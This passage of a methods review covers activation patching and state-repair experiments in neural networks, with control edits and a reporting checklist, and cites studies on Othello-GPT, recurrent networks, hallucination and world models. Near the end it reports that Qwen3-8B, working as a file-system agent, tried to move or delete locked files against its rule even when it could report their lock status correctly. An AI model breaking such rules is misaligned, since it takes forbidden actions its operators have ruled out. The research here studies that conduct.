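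An early state repair should therefore target the token where a fact enters the input, and a late one should target the token where the network uses the fact. The repairs by Tang and colleagues (early, at the object's name) and by Ravulapalli and colleagues (often late, at the end of the question) fit this pattern.

Garg and Beck's results also help explain why some corruptions have no effect. Their 10-layer network still gave the right answer half the time when 40% of the numbers in a sequence were wrong. If the surrounding tokens imply the correct state, the network may recover from a false value at one early token, even though it uses that value when nothing contradicts it.

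### Which recurrent networks can remove an error

A transformer can attend to every earlier token, whereas a recurrent network compresses earlier tokens into a *hidden state* $h_t$, which it updates at each token. If the recurrent network has only one layer, later steps have no access to an older copy of the state after $h_t$ is edited, and whether the edit lasts depends on how the network updates $h_t$.

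Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove a limit on networks whose update is *affine*:

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ depend on the current token $x_t$ but not on the hidden state. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has this form.

Take a network that tracks the order of three objects as they change places. Swapping the same two objects twice restores the original order, so a network that tracks perfectly must return to the hidden state it had before. Let $c_g$ be the hidden state that represents order $g$, and let $A_s h + b_s$ be the combined effect of the two swaps on a hidden state $h$. Then $A_s c_g + b_s = c_g$ for every order. Subtracting the equation for one order from the equation for another gives

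$$A_s(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}$$

So the two swaps leave every direction that separates one order from another unchanged. If the hidden state contains an error $\delta$ in such a direction, then

$$A_s(c_g + \delta) + b_s = c_g + \delta$$

and the whole error is still there afterwards. An affine network that preserves every state exactly also preserves these errors. A network whose update depends on the hidden state, for example by passing it through the S-shaped tanh function, can avoid this. It can keep each $c_g$ in place and pull nearby hidden states towards it.

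Chung and colleagues added random noise to the hidden state at step 20 and compared the run with an undisturbed one. In two networks with state-dependent updates, the difference between the runs shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. It grew in an affine network called Token-gated RNN. It also shrank in Mamba and two related networks, but only because everything in their hidden states fades, not just errors.

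All the networks were trained on sequences of up to 60 steps. On the three-object task, the two state-dependent networks were still at least 90% accurate at 1,000 steps, the longest sequence tested. Mamba never learned the task. In its best runs, Token-gated RNN reached 500 steps with one layer and 1,000 with two, so a network can track a state for a long time without correcting its errors. The affine networks typically failed when the spread of hidden states for a single order had grown to about the distance between the two closest orders.

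This suggests that if an experimenter moves the hidden state all the way from $c_{g'}$, the wrong order, to $c_g$, the right one, the repair should last in either kind of network. If the edit goes only part of the way, an exact affine network would keep the partial repair, while an error-correcting network might pull the hidden state back to the wrong order. A partial repair could therefore vanish in the networks that track states best. Chung and colleagues injected random noise rather than a specific wrong state, so they did not test this. Their analysis also does not apply to transformers.

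### Is a run easier to corrupt than to correct?

When an answer needs several things to be right at once, a single edit can corrupt a clean run but may not be enough to repair a failing one. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) reports a large difference of this kind between corruption and correction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 layers.

Akarlar had the model complete each of 61 prompts 20 times, choosing words at random according to their probabilities. For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct answers and at least two hallucinated ones. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with Naypyidaw, the correct answer, and sometimes with Yangon. Two runs of the same prompt have identical activations until the model picks its first word, so the prompt cannot explain why their answers differ.

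Akarlar ran three trials on each of eight of these prompts, replacing one layer's activation at the first generated token with the activation from a run of the opposite kind.

| Patch | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation into a hallucinating run | 33.3% became correct | 16.0% |
| Hallucinated activation into a correct run | 87.5% became hallucinated | 68.5% |

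In three controls for the corrections, patching in an activation from a correct run of a different prompt produced a correct answer in 12.5% of trials, as did patching in one from another hallucinating run of the same prompt. Rerunning the prompt without a patch produced a correct answer in 10.4% of trials. Akarlar concludes that a model starts hallucinating easily and has difficulty stopping.

The corruption figures need such controls too, but have none. If only about 10% of unpatched runs were correct, the rest must have been hallucinations or fitted neither category. Over all 27 prompts, 55% of the original completions were hallucinations and 32% were correct. Unless the experiment fixed the words that followed the patch, many "corrupted" runs could have ended in a hallucination anyway. The corruption rate also showed no clear trend across layers and stayed between 58% and 67% whichever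 of the first five steps Akarlar patched, which is consistent with the patch having little effect. Patching a correct run with the activation from another correct run would show how much of the corruption comes from the hallucinated activation.

Akarlar also argues that correction needs a sustained edit, because patching layer 20 at four consecutive tokens raised the success rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. But elsewhere in the study, the success rates for patching a single token at the same layer are 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%. With 24 trials each, these rates represent only three to eight successes, so the apparent benefit of a longer edit could easily be chance.

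A sustained edit may still be necessary because text the model has already written, such as the start of "Yangon", remains in the input after the patch and can influence later tokens. In preliminary experiments, Akarlar also removed a direction associated with hallucination during generation, and the model rebuilt the signal in later layers within two or three steps. This is direct evidence that a model can undo an edit, although Akarlar doesn't report how often this happens.

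### Replacing a predicted state in a latent world model

Some networks choose actions by predicting their effects. A *latent world model* encodes an image as a vector, the *latent state*, and predicts how a planned series of actions would change it. A planner compares the predicted state with the encoding of a goal image. In a simulator, an experimenter can carry out the same actions, encode the resulting image and replace the prediction with that encoding.

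In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) first made this replacement at the end of each plan. For each starting position, they ranked 300 action sequences by how close the model expected them to come to the goal, then compared this ranking with how close they actually came. In an exploratory test with 64 starts per task, the replacement raised one model's rank correlation from 0.19 to 0.63 for pushing a T-shaped block and from 0.46 to 0.98 for moving a jointed arm. For moving a cube, the correlation stayed near zero. Correct predictions would not help there, because either the encoding or the way the planner compares it with the goal fails to reflect the cube's distance from its target.

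A follow-up with 256 new starts per task confirmed that the largest part of a state error is not always the part that matters. The researchers split the prediction error in two: a shift shared by all 300 sequences, and errors in how the sequences differ from one another. The shared shift was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the differences led to better rankings and better selected plans than correcting only the shift, even though it left more total error. (Another experiment favoured correcting the shift on two tasks, so the result depends on the setting.)

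The work on replacing a state partway through a prediction is exploratory. Min and colleagues tested two model families on four tasks, with 1,024 starts per task. At step 5, they replaced the model's error with one of equal size from a different start and let the prediction continue. They also continued from the true encoding as a reference, but mainly compared the model's own error with the borrowed ones. The model's own error led to a larger error at step 6 than the borrowed ones did in all eight combinations of model family and task. By step 20, it led to a clearly worse choice of plan only in the block-pushing task, for both model families. Most of the extra error at step 6 therefore had no detectable effect on the final choice. Errors borrowed from other action sequences with the same start also changed the next prediction more than errors from different starts, so the effect is not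 specific to a model's own mistakes.

One of their calculations shows how repairing a state can make the output worse. Let $e$ be the true encoding, $r$ the state error, $F$ the model's next prediction step and $y$ the true next encoding. Let $b = F(e) - y$ be the error that the model makes even from the correct state, and let $d = F(e+r) - F(e)$ be the change caused by the state error. The squared error of the next prediction is then

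$$\lVert F(e+r) - y \rVert^2 = \lVert b \rVert^2 + \lVert d \rVert^2 + 2\langle b, d \rangle$$

If $b$ and $d$ point in sufficiently opposite directions, the last term is negative enough that the model predicts better from the wrong state than from the right one. In the arm task, one model's own error disturbed the next prediction more than an error borrowed from the same start, but the prediction was closer to the truth because $b$ and $d$ cancelled more. Othello-GPT could likewise reach a legal move by misapplying a rule to a wrong board, and repairing the board would then produce an illegal move.

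### A rule for choosing the site

The experimenter should begin with the narrowest edit: one layer, early enough for the output to depend on later computation, at the token that matters most at that depth. The next step is to read the state again after every later layer and at the next few tokens. Let $s_k$ be a probe's score for the correct state minus its score for the wrong one, $k$ layers after the edit. The share of the repair that remains is

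$$\frac{s_k^{\text{edited}} - s_k^{\text{failing}}}{s_k^{\text{clean}} - s_k^{\text{failing}}}$$

A value near 1 means the repair is still in place, and a value near 0 means the network has restored the old state. The reading should come from a different probe than the one that supplied the edit, because the residual stream carries an added vector forward and the original probe may still detect it even if later layers ignore it. Readings at later tokens are stronger evidence, since only the network's attention can have carried the state there.

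If the output is still wrong, these readings indicate what to do next:

- *The state never changed.* The edit was too weak or in the wrong place, so the experimenter should adjust its strength or site.
- *The state changed and then reverted.* The network undid the repair. The experimenter should repeat the edit in the following layers, then include the earlier tokens that still carry the old state.
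- *The state stayed correct until the output formed.* The repair failed. The likely explanations are a readout failure or another copy of the state that the probe does not read.

The best edit is the narrowest one that keeps the state correct and ends before the layers where the answer forms. If only an edit to every layer at every relevant token works, the experimenter can conclude that the output depends on that part of the input, but not that an internal state error caused the failure.

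## Controls, and how a test can mislead

Even a narrow edit at a well-chosen layer can remove an illegal move without correcting the model's internal board. It can also fail to remove an illegal move that was caused by an error in that board. Experimenters use control edits to detect both problems.

### The edit writes the answer, not the state

An edit meant to change D5 from white to black might only lower the score for B5. An experimenter who checks only B5 cannot tell whether the edit corrected the disc or just suppressed that move. Correcting the disc should also lower the scores of D3 and F5, which are legal only if D5 is white, and raise the score of C6, which is legal only if D5 is black. Suppressing B5 alone would leave those three scores roughly unchanged. The position vectors in the Manhattan network need a similar check because they also encode the legal moves.

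*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) describes state directions that fail such a check. Two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, managed a small file system in which each file was locked or unlocked, and had to archive the unlocked log files without touching the locked ones. The researchers estimated directions that changed a model's answer when it was asked whether a file was locked. Patching along these directions just before the model issued a command had at most 2% of the effect that patching the whole activation had on the probability of moving the file. A direction estimated from the command itself had most of that effect. The directions that changed the answer were therefore not a general record of the lock status that the model used for both the answer and the command.

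A state edit should also leave unrelated facts unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, Mouseli and Moayedi added a probe's direction for one file's lock and asked the model about every file. They required the target file's answer to shift more than it did under any of 24 random directions, and the other files' answers to shift less than half as much as the target's. None of the 36 combinations of file, layer, strength and probe met both criteria. In the four cases where the edit shifted the target's answer more than every random direction did, the other answers shifted 0.68 to 1.23 times as much as the target's. Asking only about the target file would have made these four edits look successful.

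A test is most convincing when the correct outcome appears in neither of the original runs. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers many times. The input gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the network has to apply the relations in sequence to reach the final entity. One type of network stores the current entity at the token where it will output the answer. When the researchers replaced that activation in one run (the recipient) with the activation from another (the donor), the network applied the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity. For example, if the donor's entity is 7 and the recipient's next relation leads from 7 to 12, the network moves to 12, whereas just copying the donor's entity would have given 7.

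### The transplant carries other information

Patching in a whole activation from another Othello game can transfer the move number, the latest move or a partly formed answer along with the colour of D5. The experimenter can test for this with a donor game that reaches the same board by a different order of moves. If that patch also changes the output, something other than the board caused the change. For the repair itself, the best donor has the same number of moves, the same player to move and a board that differs only on D5.

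Liang and colleagues used closely matched donors in a second type of looped network, which passes the current entity along the list of relations. Donor and recipient had the same 14 relations but different starting entities. After a patch at the fifth relation, the entity at the next relation was the one that follows from the donor's entity in 90.6% of 64 cases, and the final answer was the one that follows from it in 73.4%. The patch could not have carried that answer, because each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the activation at the fifth relation contained nothing about the nine relations after it.

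Close matching does not guarantee that two runs differ in the *current* state. Mouseli and Moayedi built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a file started out locked or unlocked. In some pairs, a later message said the lock had been switched without giving its new value, so the file that started unlocked was now locked, and vice versa. In 53 of 122 such pairs, both Qwen3-8B's answer about the lock and its preference for moving the file followed the outdated value. Patching the tokens after the opening value, at layer 20, recovered 81% of the difference in that preference. The model was using the old lock state, but the high recovery could be mistaken for strong evidence that it used the current one. Normalised recovery compares two runs without measuring whether either is right, so experimenters need pairs in which the current state differs from the value stated in the prompt.

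Swapping only the part of the activation that encodes the state also limits what a transplant transfers. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained recurrent networks to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, with 60 possible orders. These orders divide into 20 sets of three, and in one network, three dimensions of the hidden state encoded which set the current order belonged to. Zhang and Li swapped such components between two runs and then gave both runs the same further inputs. Each run's later predictions reflected the set from the other run, although the rest of its hidden state had not been swapped.

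### Any disturbance would have helped

The usual check for general disturbance is a random edit of the same size, known as a *matched-norm random edit*.

The first type of network that Liang and colleagues studied marks each relation as waiting or already used. They replaced a waiting relation's activation with its activation from two passes later, after the network had used it. The network then took the correct step in only 9.4% of cases. Adding the average difference between the activations of waiting and used relations restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without any edit. Adding a random vector of the same size left accuracy at 9.4%.

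Random edits can also outperform the intended one. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, tried to correct language models' decisions about whether to answer a request directly, call a tool, ask for missing details or decline. They added a separate direction for each common type of wrong decision. In Mistral-7B, this produced a net gain of 12 correct decisions, but the reversed direction gained 19 and random directions gained 29 on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the intended one.

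A single random edit is a poor benchmark because results vary so much. In Qwen2.5-7B, ten random directions gained 25 decisions on average, but the best gained 50. The intended direction gained 79. With many random edits, the experimenter can calculate how often chance would do this well:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random edits at least as good as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of random edits}}$$

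For three other models, Li and Li ran 59 random edits each. None matched the intended edit, so $p = 1/60 \approx 0.017$.

Even a large set of random edits is a weak control, because a random edit barely changes Othello-GPT's encoding of any disc. In a space of 512 dimensions, only about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 4%, of a random direction's length typically lies along any particular direction. A stricter control is a *wrong-state edit*, which uses the same method to change a disc that has no bearing on B5. If that also stops the network from playing B5, correcting D5 was probably not what fixed the move.

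A *no-change edit* replaces an activation with itself. The output should stay the same, and if it doesn't, the code has a bug. When a model writes long text, the experimenter also needs to rerun it without an edit. Mouseli and Moayedi repeated 150 decisions per condition this way, with settings that always choose the most probable token. When the models reasoned before acting, only 96 to 117 of the 150 commands matched the earlier run, because the software does not reproduce long outputs exactly. If the researchers had compared edited runs with stored ones, they could have mistaken these differences for effects of the edit, so they reran both conditions in the same session.

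### A null result comes from a weak edit

If an edit doesn't change the output, the edit may be ineffective or the network may not use the state. To tell which, experimenters need a *positive control*, an edit that should work. Adding the correct answer's direction in the last layer, as in the binding study, shows that the code can change an output. Patching in the whole activation from a matched donor shows whether the chosen layer and token can affect the output. If that patch works and the smaller edit fails, the smaller edit's direction or strength is wrong.

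Mouseli and Moayedi used this comparison to test several directions for a file's lock. In 120 pairs of prompts for each model, they patched the activation at the last token of the question about the lock, either whole or along one direction. The table gives the results for the late layers of Qwen3-8B. The middle column shows how well each direction separates locked from unlocked files.

| Direction | Reading the lock | Share of the full patch's effect |
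|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe trained at the same token | Nearly perfect | At most 2% |
| Mean difference over ordinary prompts | Slightly worse | Most |
| Mean difference over matched pairs | Slightly worse | Nearly all |
| Random | Sometimes well above chance | None |

An experimenter who tried only the most accurate probe would have concluded that the lock does not affect the model's output. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern.

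An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose locking a file raises one number in the activation by 10 and another by 1. The first number also varies a lot for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 10, while the second has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The most accurate linear probe weights each number by its shift divided by its variance:

$$w \propto \left(\frac{10}{10^2},\; \frac{1}{0.1^2}\right) = (0.1,\; 100)$$

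The probe therefore relies almost entirely on the second number. If later layers use only the first, an edit along the probe's direction will do almost nothing. An edit along the mean-difference direction, (10, 1), will change the number those layers use.

Mean differences do not always outperform linear probe vectors, which worked well for edits in Othello-GPT. Experimenters should therefore measure a direction's effect instead of inferring it from probe accuracy. Mouseli and Moayedi note that a large effect shows that changing the direction is enough to shift the output, but not that the model relies on that direction alone.

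A repair can also fail because it relies on a distinction the network doesn't represent. The network that encodes 20 sets of three orders may not encode the exact order separately, so the experimenter would have nothing to write in.

### The net gain hides damage

An edit that fixes 107 decisions and spoils 52 has the same net gain as one that fixes 55 and spoils none. Li and Li tracked every decision that received their edit in Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model. A classifier that took the activations as input triggered the edit on 200 wrong decisions and 93 correct ones.

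| Before the edit | After the edit | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 107 |
| Wrong | A different wrong action | 46 |
| Wrong | The same wrong action | 47 |
| Correct | Still correct | 41 |
| Correct | Wrong | 52 |

Despite the net gain of 55, the edit turned more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to into errors. Of the wrong decisions that changed, 46 (30%) became a different error. A measure of how many outputs changed would count these as successes.

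The same change in behavior can be right or wrong depending on the request. Suppose an edit makes a model ask the user for details instead of calling a flight-search tool. This is a repair if the user forgot to name a departure city. If no available tool can answer the request, the model should have declined, so the edit has replaced one error with another. If the request was complete, the edit has replaced a correct decision with an error.

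The denominator matters as well. Phi-3.5-mini made 264 correct decisions in total, so the 52 spoiled ones are 20% of all correct decisions but 56% of those the edit touched. In Qwen3-8B, the edit spoiled none of 211 correct decisions, but it touched only six of them. Zero out of six is compatible with a true damage rate as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

at 95% confidence. The zero mainly shows that the classifier rarely selected correct decisions.

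Tracking the outcome of each decision can also raise doubts about what an edit does. In Qwen3-8B, the edit led to the correct action 38 times. Adjusting the final scores directly did so 37 times, though it sent more decisions to other wrong actions (21 against 14, a difference that could be chance). The activation edit may therefore have done little more than favour one action. Li and Li's audit does not test whether state errors cause output errors, because its directions represent types of wrong decision, not facts about the world, but a test of state repair needs the same table of outcomes.

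### The probe falls silent, but the behaviour does not recover

After a repair, a probe may indicate a correct state while the output stays wrong. This happened in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, where the probe's alarm rate fell from 96–100% to 32–39%. When the probe detected a planted error in a multi-step arithmetic problem, one method had the model redo the earlier step and inserted the new result into the text. On 65 problems, this corrected 21 of Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers but made 16 of its right answers wrong.

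This small improvement is weak evidence that the planted errors did little harm, because there was little accuracy to recover. Without a planted error, the models solved only 23–31% of the problems. Planting one lowered this by at most 8 percentage points, so undoing the damage could add at most about 8 points on average. Repair produced a net gain of five correct answers on the 65 problems, or 7.7 points. The planted errors may therefore have done about as much harm as they could, while most answers would have been wrong anyway. Comparing the repaired runs with runs that never contained an error would make this clear.

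The researchers edited the text rather than the activations, so the result cannot show whether the direction the probe reads affects the answer. The new value may also be wrong even when the probe detects no error, because the probe learned to recognise planted errors, and a mistake the model makes when redoing a step may look different.

Mouseli and Moayedi found a similar gap after inserting an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command. Qwen3-8B could then identify the locked files almost perfectly, yet over 400 prompts, its attempts to move or delete them rose from 21 to 32. The share of attempts that broke the rule fell from 49% to 32%, but only because the model made 101 attempts instead of 43. When the model wrote its own reasoning first, it broke the rule three times in 52 attempts. These remaining violations look like readout failures, because the model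 broke the rule even though it could report the state correctly.

### Controls where the true state process is known

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) tested state edits against an exactly known target. In a *hidden Markov model*, a process moves at random between hidden states, and each state produces visible symbols with fixed probabilities. The paper used four states and six symbols, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol. The task had three versions, in which the symbols revealed the hidden state well, moderately and barely, respectively.

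X wrote in a state by replacing the activation at one position with the average activation for that state. The network's prediction should then match the symbol probabilities of that state. The table gives the KL divergence between the two, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Symbols reveal the state | No edit | Right state | Wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Moderately | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
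| Barely | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the first two rows, only the right state helps. In the last row, the right state brings the prediction 43% closer to the target, but the wrong state does almost as well. Without the wrong-state edit, an experimenter would have attributed this improvement to the right state, although any of these averages could produce it.

X also swapped in activations from other runs, which avoids using averages that the network might never produce itself. When the symbols revealed the state well, activations from runs in a different state changed the prediction 27 times as much as activations from runs in the same state. When the symbols barely revealed the state, they changed it only three times as much, and both effects were tiny.

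As a further control, X compared a trained network with an untrained one. It grouped each network's activations into four clusters and checked whether the moves between clusters followed the true probabilities. When the states were easy to read, the untrained network's clusters did this almost as well as the trained network's (a divergence of 0.120 against 0.114), so finding the right state process in the activations was not evidence that training had put it there. Training made a clear difference only in the moderate version.

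Even a known target does not rule out an edit that writes the answer. X edited an activation labelled "resid_post_1", which in the usual numbering from zero is the output of the second and last layer. Hardly any computation follows, so the edit may have set the symbol probabilities directly. Editing an earlier layer and checking the following symbol as well would be a better test. If the process is in state $k$ now, the next state is $j$ with probability $T_{kj}$, and state $j$ produces symbol $v$ with probability $E_{jv}$. The following symbol should therefore be $v$ with probability

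$$\sum_j T_{kj} E_{jv}$$

An edit that only wrote in the current symbol's probabilities would be unlikely to get this right.

### A reporting checklist

This example continues the earlier experiment, in which a network made 100 illegal moves, 60 of them while its internal board was wrong. The experiment and all the numbers are invented.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| How the experimenter chose the runs | First illegal move in each unseen game; 60 of 100 moves were illegal on the true board but legal on the probed one |
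| Place, direction and strength of the edit | Layer 4, latest position, mean-difference direction; strength chosen on separate games |
| What happened to every failing run | 48 became legal, 4 changed to another illegal move, 8 stayed the same |
| Random edits of the same size | 59 directions; 6 runs repaired on average, 9 at most |
| Wrong-state edit | Changing an irrelevant disc repaired 5 |
| No-change edit | No output changed |
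| Positive control | A whole activation from a game with the same board repaired 54 |
| Other consequences of the state | 85% of the other moves that depend on the disc changed as they should |
| Damage to correct outputs | 3 spoiled, out of 30 the edit touched and 900 in total |
| State after the edit, read by a second probe | Still correct before the output in 55 runs; the other 5 had reverted and stayed illegal |

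The random and wrong-state edits repaired about the same number of runs, so roughly 42 of the 48 repairs came from correcting the right disc. The effect on other moves makes it unlikely that the edit only suppressed the illegal one. Of the 12 runs that stayed illegal, five are inconclusive because the network restored the old board. In the other seven, the board stayed correct, so these may be readout failures, unless the network used another copy of the board. The edit damaged 10% of the correct outputs it touched, or 0.3% of all correct outputs, but this is only three cases, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.
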